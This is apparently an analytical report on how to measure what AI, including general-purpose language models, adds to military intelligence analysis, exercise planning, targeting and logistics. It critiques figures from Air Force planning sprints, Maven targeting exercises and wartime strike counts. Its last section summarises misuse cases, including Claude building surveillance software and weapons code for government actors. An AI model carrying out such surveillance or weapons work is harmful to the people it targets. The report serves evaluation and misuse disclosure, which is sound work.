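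| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% (first group) | 78% (second group) |
| Set B | 68% (second group) | 73% (first group) |

On the same images, accuracy rose by 6 points for set A and 5 for set B, so the lesson raised accuracy by about 5.5 points. The paper reports 9 points because it subtracts the first group's rise (from 72 to 73 percent) from the second group's (from 68 to 78 percent). This would isolate the lesson's effect if only the second group had taken the lesson. Because both groups took it, its effect cancels out, leaving mainly the difference in difficulty between the two sets, counted twice.

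The mistake also changes the paper's main conclusion. Kamali and colleagues attribute the improvement to real photographs, for which they report a gain of 14.2 points. Comparing the same images gives a gain of about 3 points for real photographs and 8 for AI-generated ones. The lesson still seems to have worked, because the analysts also became better at telling the two kinds of image apart in another of the paper's analyses, which averages over both groups (p = 0.003).

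Kamali and colleagues had registered this regression in advance. Registration prevents researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the results, but the registered analysis can still be wrong. Evaluators can catch this kind of error by simulating data with a known effect and checking that the planned analysis recovers it.

### What the public studies measured

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) ran a pilot with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force. They built an assistant that runs offline and uses military manuals to answer questions. The analysts and the assistant took the same ten-question multiple-choice test on the basics of radio waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual during the test.

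| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Assistant, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Assistant, with justifications | 8 | 20.3 |

The assistant scored 8/10, equal to the lowest human score and below the human average of 9.5, although the paper's summary says it matched "the human score (8/10)". The summary also compares the assistant's time of 7.1 minutes with a human average of 26.5, but the assistant took 7.1 minutes only when it answered with a letter and gave no reasons. When it also gave justifications, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, it took longer than the analyst with the same score.

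The pilot does not estimate uplift, because it measured the analysts' baseline and the model alone, but not analysts working with the assistant. Analysts who checked every one of the assistant's answers against the manual might save no time. The test also left little room for greater accuracy, since three of the four analysts already had full marks.

The pilot's other half is more useful. The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7, so it is hard enough for help to matter. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the assistant. If all four work by hand first and with AI second, any improvement could come from practice. It would be better to give them reports of similar difficulty and have two analysts start with each method, though four people will be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.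 The assistant ran on Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model from 2024, and a current model would probably score higher.

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, argue that general-purpose models are on track to automate much strategic analysis by combining satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents. Their abstract mentions a "preliminary uplift study" but gives no participants, comparison group or result, so it can't be used as a source for an uplift figure. One author says in a Manifund grant application, *First paper on governing automated OSINT and scoping an institutional home*, that conference reviewers had criticised the paper and that the problems were fixable. Anyone citing the study should check whether people worked with the models at all.

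Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The study used interviews, focus groups and an exercise, which can show what people want from AI but not how much it improves their work.

Business researchers have tested whether AI helps with similar kinds of judgement. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, a general-purpose model modestly improved managers' answers to strategy problems, as rated by experts. A more specialised AI agent helped only the experienced managers. Highly educated participants changed their beliefs more, especially with the agent, but their answers did not improve. An intelligence trial should look for the same pattern by asking analysts how confident they are before and after they consult the model.

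*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared models with 346 managers and three investors at forecasting how new ventures would do. Combining people with models did not beat the best model alone. This is a good reason to also run the model by itself on the cases in any trial, which takes little extra work. If the model outscores the analysts who use it, as models often outscored the novices in the computer-based biology study, the agency may gain more from changing how its analysts work than from buying a better model.

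### Common failures and how to spot them

| Failure | What it looks like in a report |
|---|---|
| No analyst used the model | The headline compares a model's score or speed with people's, and no group worked with both |
| Flattering human comparison | "Human level" in the summary turns out to be the weakest participant in the results |
| AI in the control group | "Internet access" for the control group, with no word on AI search and no usage logs |
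| Changing model | A product name without a version, settings or dates |
| Cases too easy | The control group scores close to full marks |
| Practice mistaken for uplift | Everyone works unaided first and with the model second |
| Unequal sets of cases | Different cases before and after, with no accuracy given for each set under each condition |
| Judgements counted as people | Thousands of judgements from a few dozen analysts, a narrow interval and no adjustment for repeated answers |
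| Graders who can tell | No account of how the evaluator disguised the products, and no figure for agreement between graders |
| Uneven dropout | Fewer people in the results than at the start, with most of the losses in one group |
| Switched outcome | The plan names accuracy, but the headline is about speed |
| Lucky subgroup | A claim about novices or veterans that rests on about ten people |
| Overstated null | "No significant difference" becomes "no effect", with no interval |

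## Comparing military staffs with and without AI in exercises

In an exercise, a whole staff fights a simulated war with its own commander, networks and procedures, whereas analysts in a controlled trial work without most of their usual surroundings. Armed forces hold exercises mainly for practice, but they also use them to try out software, and several of the best-known figures on military AI come from exercises.

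### What an exercise can show

Exercises can expose problems between people or between systems. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has run an exercise called Scarlet Dragon about four times a year since 2020 to practise moving from intelligence to a strike. In the spring 2026 round, officers found several faults in how data moved to and from a new intelligence ground station, according to Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). They also practised sharing data while an enemy disrupted their links and listened for their transmissions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed the Maven Smart System, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. A trial with clean files on a working network would probably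 have missed these problems.

An exercise can also show whether people use a tool when they are busy, and whether the officer who has to approve its output can keep up.

Exercises are a poor way to establish whether AI caused a staff to perform better. A corps holds only a few a year. Because a staff works as one team, one run with the software and one without it give only two observations, however many soldiers take part. Often there is no run without the software, so evaluators compare the results with those of an earlier exercise or even an earlier war. The staff know which tools are being tested, and the organisers may want those tools to succeed.

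A headline number from an exercise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was compared with whom, when timing started and stopped, and whether the output was usable. The US Air Force's planning experiments show how much these details matter.

### DASH-2 and the 400-fold figure

In 2025 the Air Force began a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas working with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, to build tools for one part of the managers' work. After the first sprint, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

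DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for a target that somebody had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools. Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the AI model of that name, told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out a 400-fold difference from these figures. Staff took 960 seconds for three plans, or 320 seconds each, and the software took 0.8 seconds each:

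$$\frac{960/3}{8/10} = \frac{320}{0.8} = 400 = 120 \times \frac{10}{3}$$

The right-hand side splits the figure into two factors. The software produced its set of options 120 times faster, and the set was 10/3 times as large. A commander who wants three good options benefits from the shorter wait but may have no use for seven more options.

The timing also ended before anyone checked the software's plans. General Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. If an officer needed 95 seconds to check each of the ten plans, the software and the officer together would take as long as the unaided staff,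 though they might end up with more usable plans. The Air Force has not published how long each side took to produce a plan that an officer would sign, which would be a more useful comparison.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favorable to the software. It put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and mentioned a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. This does not necessarily contradict General Claude, because the unaided staff may have produced many bad plans too. The department did not publish the staff's rate of bad plans.

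The official output figures are harder to reconcile with his. The department reported 30 times more options than human-only teams produced, but his count of ten plans against three is only about three times as many. The department added that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a person reading all of one tool's solutions within the hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. These figures measure how much the software produced, and most of it could not have helped anyone because no one would have had time to read it.

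In the experiment, developers first watched crews work without help. The final demonstrations then compared human-only teams with teams that had the tools, on speed, quantity and quality. That comparison could have produced an estimate of uplift, but the published numbers are mostly for the software working alone.

### DASH-3 and the 97 percent figure

DASH-3 took place in September 2025 with American, British and Canadian personnel. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting ship. The main results come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

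| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

These results are more impressive than those of DASH-2 because they include quality. If they are right, the best tool was faster and made far fewer errors. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, described the software as "up to 90% faster", which doesn't match the times. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves nearly two minutes, and getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95 percent. The figures may be rounded or come from different comparisons, and the article does not make clear whether 19 minutes was the time for one plan or several.

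The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent appears to describe the human participants as a whole. Picking the best of several tools favours the software even if the tools are equally good. If six tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time and graders judged 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 percent. Henley gives neither the number of plans nor the other tools' scores, so readers can't work out how much luck contributed. Luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap, but the tool will probably score somewhat below 97 percent for its next customer.

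Ohlund gave several more serious caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other services and kinds of warfare. One enlisted participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of the classified networks and data that participants normally use, so that companies could take part without lengthy security checks.

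Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapons data. People under pressure forgot or misremembered some of this, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget. The organisers had more or less intended people's lapses, since they wanted participants to feel stressed.

The best tool's developers had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The figure of under one minute excludes the time they spent on this. The human planners got no equivalent help, and might have done much better than 48 percent with a tidy, searchable version of the same documents. A third group with the cleaned data but no AI would have shown how much of the gain came from the cleaning.

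Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force identifies in producing an executable plan, and speeding up that step does not establish how much faster the rest would go.

The human score may still be realistic for a bad day in a war, when tired people face problems they have never trained for. DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that planning software can help a staff in that position, but much weaker evidence that the software would beat experienced planners at their usual work with their usual data.

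It also does not show whether developers had fixed the fault that General Claude described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The tools therefore did not have to determine how cloud would affect a weapon.

One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. An evaluator should count the time the crew takes to finish the remaining work.

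The series has since become more ambitious. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, June 2026) describes a two-week event that brought together AI services from earlier sprints. Another 2026 account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, 2026), describes a promising design in which researchers recorded baseline runs and runs with companies' tools, and participants could see each run's measurements immediately. Government-owned software connected the competing tools, which should make it easier to swap one component without changing the rest. But the account gives no performance figures. It also omits the order of the runs, so readers cannot rule out that participants improved through practice.

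### Whether the DASH tools were general-purpose models

The Air Force did not identify the companies in DASH-3, and no public source establishes what kind of AI the best tool used. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) and warned about using large language models not trained on military jargon. His remarks suggest that some of the tools contained language models, but do not reveal which tools or what the models did.

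According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, the company Raft took part in a sprint at the Las Vegas centre where the Air Force held DASH-1. One of Raft's products combined data, AI agents and language models. A second, StarSage, was the "decision engine", and Raft says it responded successfully to hostile formations 99 percent of the time in under two seconds. The announcement does not specify whether StarSage relied on a language model, so this figure may not measure the performance of a general-purpose model.

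The task does little to show whether the tool was a language model or conventional optimisation software. Conventional software can match weapons to targets from a table of ranges and probabilities and list thousands of answers with little computation, so producing 6,000 solutions in an hour does not indicate a language model. The infrared error does not indicate one either, since a conventional program would make the same mistake if its developers left out cloud cover. General Claude explained that developers had lacked the time to include all the relevant factors. According to a McKinsey consultant in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, only generative AI hallucinates, but every kind of AI model has problems with accuracy.

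A language model may well have processed the briefing documents or generated explanations of the options for the crew. But until the Air Force publishes what each component did, the DASH results are evidence about planning software in general, and the 400-fold and 97 percent figures can't be treated as the uplift from a general-purpose model.

### Scarlet Dragon and the cell of 20

The claim that about 20 people matched a targeting cell of some 2,000 comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The exercise rounds begin with simple simulations of the targeting process and end with live fire at practice targets.

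Probasco reported in August 2024 that the corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Her study covers how the corps built the system, and she considered details of its operational use inappropriate to publish, so the study does not define "performance" or give the measurements behind the claim. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) attributes the finding to a joint analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so it is based on more than a soldier's impression.

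The comparison is still loose. The 2003 cell worked in a real war and, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, covered a wide area and numerous targets. It also used the computers and satellites of its time. The two headcounts may also cover different things. If the 2,000 include people elsewhere who collected and prepared data, a fair count for the new cell should include everyone who does that work today, and perhaps the system's engineers too. Probasco found that at least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, had helped develop the system.

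A second figure comes from Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander. In the first round in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. The handover took 743 minutes. By August 2024 it took less than one, Army Times reported. But the first attempt, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge, "did not go especially well", so much of the gain may have come from fixing a prototype. A more useful baseline would be how long the corps took to pass on a target by its ordinary methods in 2020.

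Bloomberg published a third figure in February 2024, in an article that OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises. An officer estimated being able to make 80 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per decision from two minutes to 45 seconds, a much smaller gain than 100-fold. The figure is also easier to interpret because it concerns one person doing one task. But it is an estimate from memory and doesn't include the number of wrong decisions. The officer could be saving those 75 seconds because everything is on one screen, or by thinking less about each case.

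The corps also has a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. At the officer's estimated rate, that would take 12 or 13 people working only on these decisions.

### What the dates rule out

Sources differ on when the corps matched the 2003 cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 2022, while CSIS places the assessment in the 2023–24 exercises. Both dates are too early for the corps to have used Claude, the first leading model on the classified networks where Maven runs.

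| Claim or event | Date | AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on a target takes under a minute instead of 743 | 2020 to August 2024 | Image recognition and software that moves requests between staff |
| About 20 people match a cell of some 2,000 | 2022 or 2023–24 | The same |
| 80 decisions an hour instead of 30 | Published February 2024 | Maven as a whole |
| Palantir and Anthropic announce Claude for classified networks | November 2024 | General-purpose language model |
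| The first three DASH sprints | 2025 | Mostly undisclosed, with language models in at least some tools |

Probasco finished her interviews in February 2024, and her description of Maven mentions no language model. It covers computer vision, a map, digital approval of requests, and direct access to satellite data that Army fire planners had found hard to get. Someone may have been testing an early language model informally, but today's models cannot have contributed to the 20-to-2,000 result.

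The corps revised its procedures as developers updated the software in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. By August 2024, the corps had held at least ten rounds of exercises. A staff that repeats a task so often, with engineers in the room and a commander who judges it by targeting efficiency, would probably improve even with mediocre software.

The only public figure for what language models add to targeting comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and cited by CSIS. The official credited language models with a fivefold increase in speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. This fits Manson's explanation in the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models do not find the targets but speed up the steps that lead to a decision.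 The official may be right, but nobody can check the figure without a task, a baseline or an error rate, and it is unclear whether the two gains multiply to a fiftyfold increase.

Exercises held since language models arrived have yielded fewer public numbers than earlier exercises. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes troops testing drones and counter-drone technology in December 2025 while sharing target data through Maven. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) quotes a sergeant major of the Army's V Corps who saw "significant, tangible benefits" from systems such as Maven. It also quotes Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst at the corps, who warned that poorly set-up tools could give inconsistent or unusable results. Neither source gives a measurement. There are wartime strike counts from after language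 models arrived, but they have other problems.

### Logistics

Supply planning looks like a good place to measure uplift. It involves a great deal of reading and arithmetic, and it has outcomes that people can count. Three measures are particularly useful:

- Planning time is the time from a commander's request to an approved supply plan.
- Fill rate is the share of requests that the supply system meets from available stock. Evaluators should report how much stock that required, because a staff can improve the rate simply by hoarding.
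- Readiness is the share of vehicles or units fit to do their job.

A language model can affect planning time directly. It has less influence on fill rate, which also depends on trucks and stocks, and even less on readiness, which also depends on mechanics and spare parts. In a simulated war, fill rate and readiness depend partly on the simulation's rules, so an evaluator should check that those rules allow better planning to improve both.

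Public accounts of exercises contain none of these figures. In early 2025, three contracting officers used a simulated version of Maven in an exercise at Fort Bragg that lasted more than two weeks. No group did the same job without Maven. Williamson (2025), in *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise*, reports that the officers trained for about two days and came away enthusiastic. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Aditya Khurana, said that the system "significantly enhanced" the logistical support they could provide. He said it was most valuable for planning and decision making, with all operational information instantly visible to everyone. A shared map could provide that without a language model, or perhaps without any AI.

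In the spring 2026 Scarlet Dragon exercise, soldiers had to plan supplies for more than 14 days of combat. The exercise was classified, and the officers who spoke to Breaking Defense gave no results, but they did describe what was holding them back. The corps wants a dashboard that predicts what units will need. Supply reports start with the smallest units, and by the time they reach corps headquarters they may be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate. Even if a model reads such a report in a second, its ammunition figures are still out of date. The corps is therefore looking at encrypted devices that would let companies of soldiers send their figures to Maven sooner. If Maven's forecasts then improve, the improvement may be due more to the devices than to the forecasting model.

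Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reached a similar conclusion when they worked out how AI could help resupply artillery with ammunition. They think it could bring gains comparable to 20 people doing the work of 2,000, but the system they propose does not yet exist, so these gains are predictions. They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because individual units keep much of the data in slides and in spreadsheets of their own design.

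A language model might help with that obstacle in a way that older tools can't. Forecasting software typically predicts demand from tables of past use and can't do much with a slide or a free-text message, whereas a language model can extract the numbers and pass them on. A fair test would give two staffs the same forecasting software and the same messy files, but let only one use a language model. The evaluator would compare forecast accuracy as well as planning time, since a model that misreads a quantity could make a forecast worse.

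No public exercise has made this comparison. No public measurement shows how a general-purpose model changes planning time, fill rate or readiness in military logistics, or separates the model's effect from that of older forecasting software. Johansson and Riihonen's doubts about inventory software therefore remain unanswered.

### Attributing a gain

An exercise can show how much a language model contributes if the organizers add components one at a time. Suppose a staff takes 12 hours to write a supply plan with its old tools. Adding a shared database cuts this to seven hours, adding forecasting software cuts it to five, and adding a language model cuts it to four. The organizers could truthfully announce in a press release that a system including a language model made planning three times as fast, although the language model saved only one of the eight hours.

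The time a component saves depends on the order in which the components are added. If the staff had received the language model first, the model might have saved three hours by searching through slides, work that the database would later make unnecessary. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, so an evaluator should report what else was in place when the staff gained or lost each component. For a staff that already has the database and the forecasting software, the relevant figure for the language model is one hour.

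Four planning cells could test all four set-ups in four days, with each cell using a different one each day:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | Old tools | Database | Language model | Forecasting |
| Cell B | Database | Forecasting | Old tools | Language model |
| Cell C | Forecasting | Language model | Database | Old tools |
| Cell D | Language model | Old tools | Forecasting | Database |

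The "forecasting" set-up includes the database, and the "language model" set-up includes both the database and forecasting. Every set-up appears once in each cell and once on each day, so a strong cell or an easy day does not favour any of them. Each set-up also follows each of the others once, which helps balance what cells carry over from the day before. Four cells are too few for a precise estimate, but repeating the plan at each quarterly exercise would add four more each time.

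When an evaluator has only a finished report to go on, the following checklist helps to sort out what caused the gain.

| Possible source of the gain | Question for the report | Comparison that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Which model and version did the staff use, and for which step? | The same staff and tools with only that model switched off |
| Other AI or planning software | Which component produced the output that the headline counts? | The older software by itself |
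| Better data | Did the people with AI also get new sources or cleaner files? | The same data for everyone |
| Training and practice | How often had the staff rehearsed, and which run came first? | Equal practice, with the order varied between teams |
| Reorganisation | Did the number of people, their roles or the approval rules change? | The new organisation working with the old tools |
| Uncounted labour | Who prepared the data, maintained the software and checked the output? | Total hours worked on each side, including contractors |
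| Choice of winner | Is this the best of several tools or the average? | The winning tool on new problems |
| Convenient baseline | Is the comparison with a failed prototype, an old war or people outside their speciality? | Current staff doing familiar work with their normal tools |

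## Reading the evidence from war and from detected misuse

The organisers of an exercise can repeat it with one component switched off, but nobody can do that with the first day of a war. A company that catches a government using its model for surveillance also has no government doing the same work without the model to compare it with. In both cases, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the model, using records that people kept for other reasons or released to support an argument.

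### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS gives no source for the comparison and does not name the earlier campaign or exercise behind the implied baseline of about 100 targets a day.

The claim that 20 people with Maven matched a cell of 2,000 does not fill the gap, because it is about producing the same output with fewer staff, whereas the wartime claim is about output itself. Both may be true, but neither is evidence for the other.

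The first day of a war is also an unusual day. The attacker chooses the date, so it can gather aircraft and missiles beforehand and prepare targets for weeks. Staff plan most targets days ahead even in routine operations, so many of the 1,000 were probably on a list before the first aircraft took off. A simple model shows why this matters:

$$N = \min(L + P,\; W)$$

- $N$ is the number of targets struck in the day.
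- $L$ is the number already on the list when the war starts.
- $P$ is the number that staff prepare during the day.
- $W$ is the number that the available aircraft and munitions can attack.

As an invented example, suppose the list has 800 targets, there are enough weapons for 1,000, and Maven lets the staff prepare 300 more targets during the day instead of 50. The force would strike 850 targets without Maven and 1,000 with it, the most its weapons allow. Maven has made same-day preparation six times as productive, but the number of targets struck rises by only 18 percent. Now suppose that Maven also helped to build the list, and that the staff would have had only 80 targets ready without it. The force would then have struck 130 targets without Maven, so Maven has raised the number nearly eightfold. The force strikes 1,000 targets in a day in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from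 the count alone.

A larger fleet, more long-range missiles or an ally attacking at the same time could raise the count, $W$, with no change in software. The count also depends on what is treated as one target, because an air base can be one target or several dozen. It includes any mistaken strikes too, which is a serious matter in a war in which one strike hit a school in Minab.

The US military could settle much of this from its own records. It would need the date each target joined the list, the tool that first flagged it, the staff hours spent on it, and the number of weapons available that day. The rate in the third or fourth week of the war would be more informative than that on the first day, because the staff would have used up more of the prepared list by then.

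Claude was in use during the attack, but its contribution is even harder to estimate than Maven's. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed the use, and reports that the Pentagon had not said exactly how Claude was used. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* lists intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated combat, citing the Wall Street Journal. "Target identification" could mean picking a vehicle out of an image or summarising six reports about a building an analyst had already picked out. The second fits better with how work is usually divided between vision systems and language models.

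### The fivefold estimate

The fivefold gain in targeting speed that an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited to language models, on top of tenfold from computer vision, came without a stated task. If it applies to only one part of the work, the gain for the whole process is smaller:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/5}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the remaining time spent on tasks the model speeds up, and $S$ is the overall speedup. If those tasks take half the time, the process becomes 1.7 times as fast. If they take 80 percent, it becomes 2.8 times as fast. It becomes five times as fast only if the model speeds up everything, including waiting for a drone to arrive and for a commander to approve the strike. The official was therefore probably describing desk work, or perhaps just one kind of it.

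The figures are also hard to reconcile. A tenfold speedup followed by a fivefold one would make targeting 50 times as fast, or 15 times if the official meant to add the two. Yet CSIS puts the wartime increase in targets struck at tenfold for Maven as a whole, including both kinds of AI. Both could be right if munitions or approvals limited the number of strikes, or if staff made little use of the language model that day. The figures may also use different baselines.

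The official's agency was responsible for producing Maven's computer-vision models, so it had an interest in the answer. The official could still be right, and would know more about the work than most outsiders. But well-informed people also expected a 15-point gain in the laboratory trial of biology novices, and the trial found no gain. A planner who must use the fivefold figure should treat it as one person's impression of an unspecified task, and check whether the decision would change if the true gain were 1.5-fold.

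### The removal of Claude as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes who has a tool, for reasons unrelated to how well the tool works. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported such an event on February 27, the day before the war began. The dispute behind the order was about contract terms, not Claude's performance. This is an advantage because an army that drops a tool for working badly has usually changed other things too.

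The removal itself was slow.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude, with six months to make the change |
| February 28 | The attack on Iran begins, with Claude still running at Central Command |
| March 17 | The Pentagon's AI chief says that starting the move away from Claude will take more than a month |
| May 2 | The Pentagon announces agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks |
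| August 31 | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on the GenAI.mil chatbot service |
| September 10 | Emil Michael says about 90 percent of the classified work has moved, and all of Maven "months ago" |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The March statement comes from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The May agreements come from Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026), and the August change comes from Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) relays the BBC's report and adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because so many systems contained Claude.

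The Pentagon went on using Claude in the middle of a war, just after declaring it a risk. Michael explained that adding any model to a classified network takes a lot of effort, so nobody could have replaced Claude overnight. The delay is therefore much stronger evidence of how hard it was to switch than of how much worse the work would have been with another model.

Palantir and the Pentagon then gave favourable opinions in public, but no before-and-after measurement was made public. Vincent reported Michael's remark that Maven users preferred ChatGPT. Michael was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whichever Claude model Maven had been running, so the preference may owe as much to the models' age as to who made them. He made this point himself in another context, when he said that the leading company changes every month.

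Even good measurements would have been hard to interpret, because the tempo of operations, the number of Maven users and the available models were all changing. The usual remedy is to compare offices that switched early with offices that had not yet switched:

$$\text{effect of switching} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose offices in group A lose Claude in June, and their output rises from 100 reports a week to 104. Offices in group B keep Claude through the summer, and their output rises from 90 to 99. If group A would otherwise have gained nine reports a week, as group B did, then losing Claude reduced its output by five reports a week. Group A's figures alone would not reveal this loss, because its output still rose.

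The Pentagon's staggered timetable could have supported this comparison. Maven moved months before some other classified systems, and TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors a deadline of September 1, earlier than the wider department's. The groups would have to be doing similar work, though, and a research laboratory's work differs from a targeting cell's. Offices that found the change easy may also have switched first, which would make switching look easier than it was.

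All of this would estimate the marginal uplift of Claude over its replacement. To estimate what a language model adds in total, the Pentagon would need data from offices that had no language model for a time, perhaps because Claude was removed before the new model arrived. The Pentagon's logs may include such cases. For now, a severe loss of performance seems unlikely, since Maven has tens of thousands of users and someone would probably have complained to a reporter. A loss or gain of 10 percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

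### How Anthropic measures uplift from misuse

A model's developer has different evidence, because it can read what users asked and what the model replied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Anthropic does not define depth exactly, but uses the word for how much specialist knowledge an actor can draw on and how far into a target the actor can reach.

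This definition is sensible, but the case studies describe what people did with Claude and rarely what the same people would have done without it. In two weapons cases, Anthropic's diagrams, headed "Weapons development uplift", map Claude's use onto the stages of an engineering project. These stages don't show how much Claude helped, because a project can reach a late stage with little help from Claude or stall early despite a lot of it.

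For influence operations, by contrast, Anthropic had an outside measure of results, a six-category scale of how far content spreads. Most of the operations achieved little on that scale, however heavily they had used Claude. No such scale exists for surveillance or targeting, so it helps to separate three things.

| Case | What the user attempted | What Claude did | Result that Anthropic documents |
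|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant in Mali | A national surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards | Designed and wrote software | The platform is deployed; no count of people harmed through it |
| Religious affairs desk, China | Dossiers and daily digests on religious leaders and diaspora figures | Translated, summarised, drafted and formatted | A steady output of documents; no evidence of what officials did with them |
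| Recruiter, China | Recruiting people in Syria with access to Uyghur military units | Analysed messages, translated and drafted replies | Conversations with targets; no confirmed recruit |
| Opinion-monitoring contractor, China | Government briefings on dissidents and foreign news | Scored, rewrote and formatted articles | Regular briefings; no evidence of what officials did with them |
| Naval reconnaissance, linked to Iran | Targeting recommendations against US naval forces | Helped to build software and compile public data | Handbooks; no reported attack and no check of their accuracy |
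| Air-defence planning, China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Wrote and revised about 16 modules | Twelve versions of the software; no evidence that a military unit adopted it |
| Weapons intelligence, China | Identifying the suppliers of a foreign weapon | Gathered public information and drafted briefings | Long reports; no check that the identification was right |
| Weapons cell, Yemen | Guided weapons | Wrote software in place of engineers | One field test, which appears to have failed |

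### Surveillance in Mali and China

The Malian case is the clearest example of labour saving. One consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude as what Anthropic calls the "primary engineering workforce" for the platform. The figure of 25 million SIM cards describes the platform's reach, not how many people have been investigated. The cost of the alternative is unknown. A government that wants such a system can hire programmers or buy from a commercial surveillance vendor, one of which appears elsewhere in Anthropic's case studies. Claude's uplift was a year and the difference in price if Mali would otherwise have bought a similar product a year later, but if Mali could not have afforded one, Claude made the system possible.

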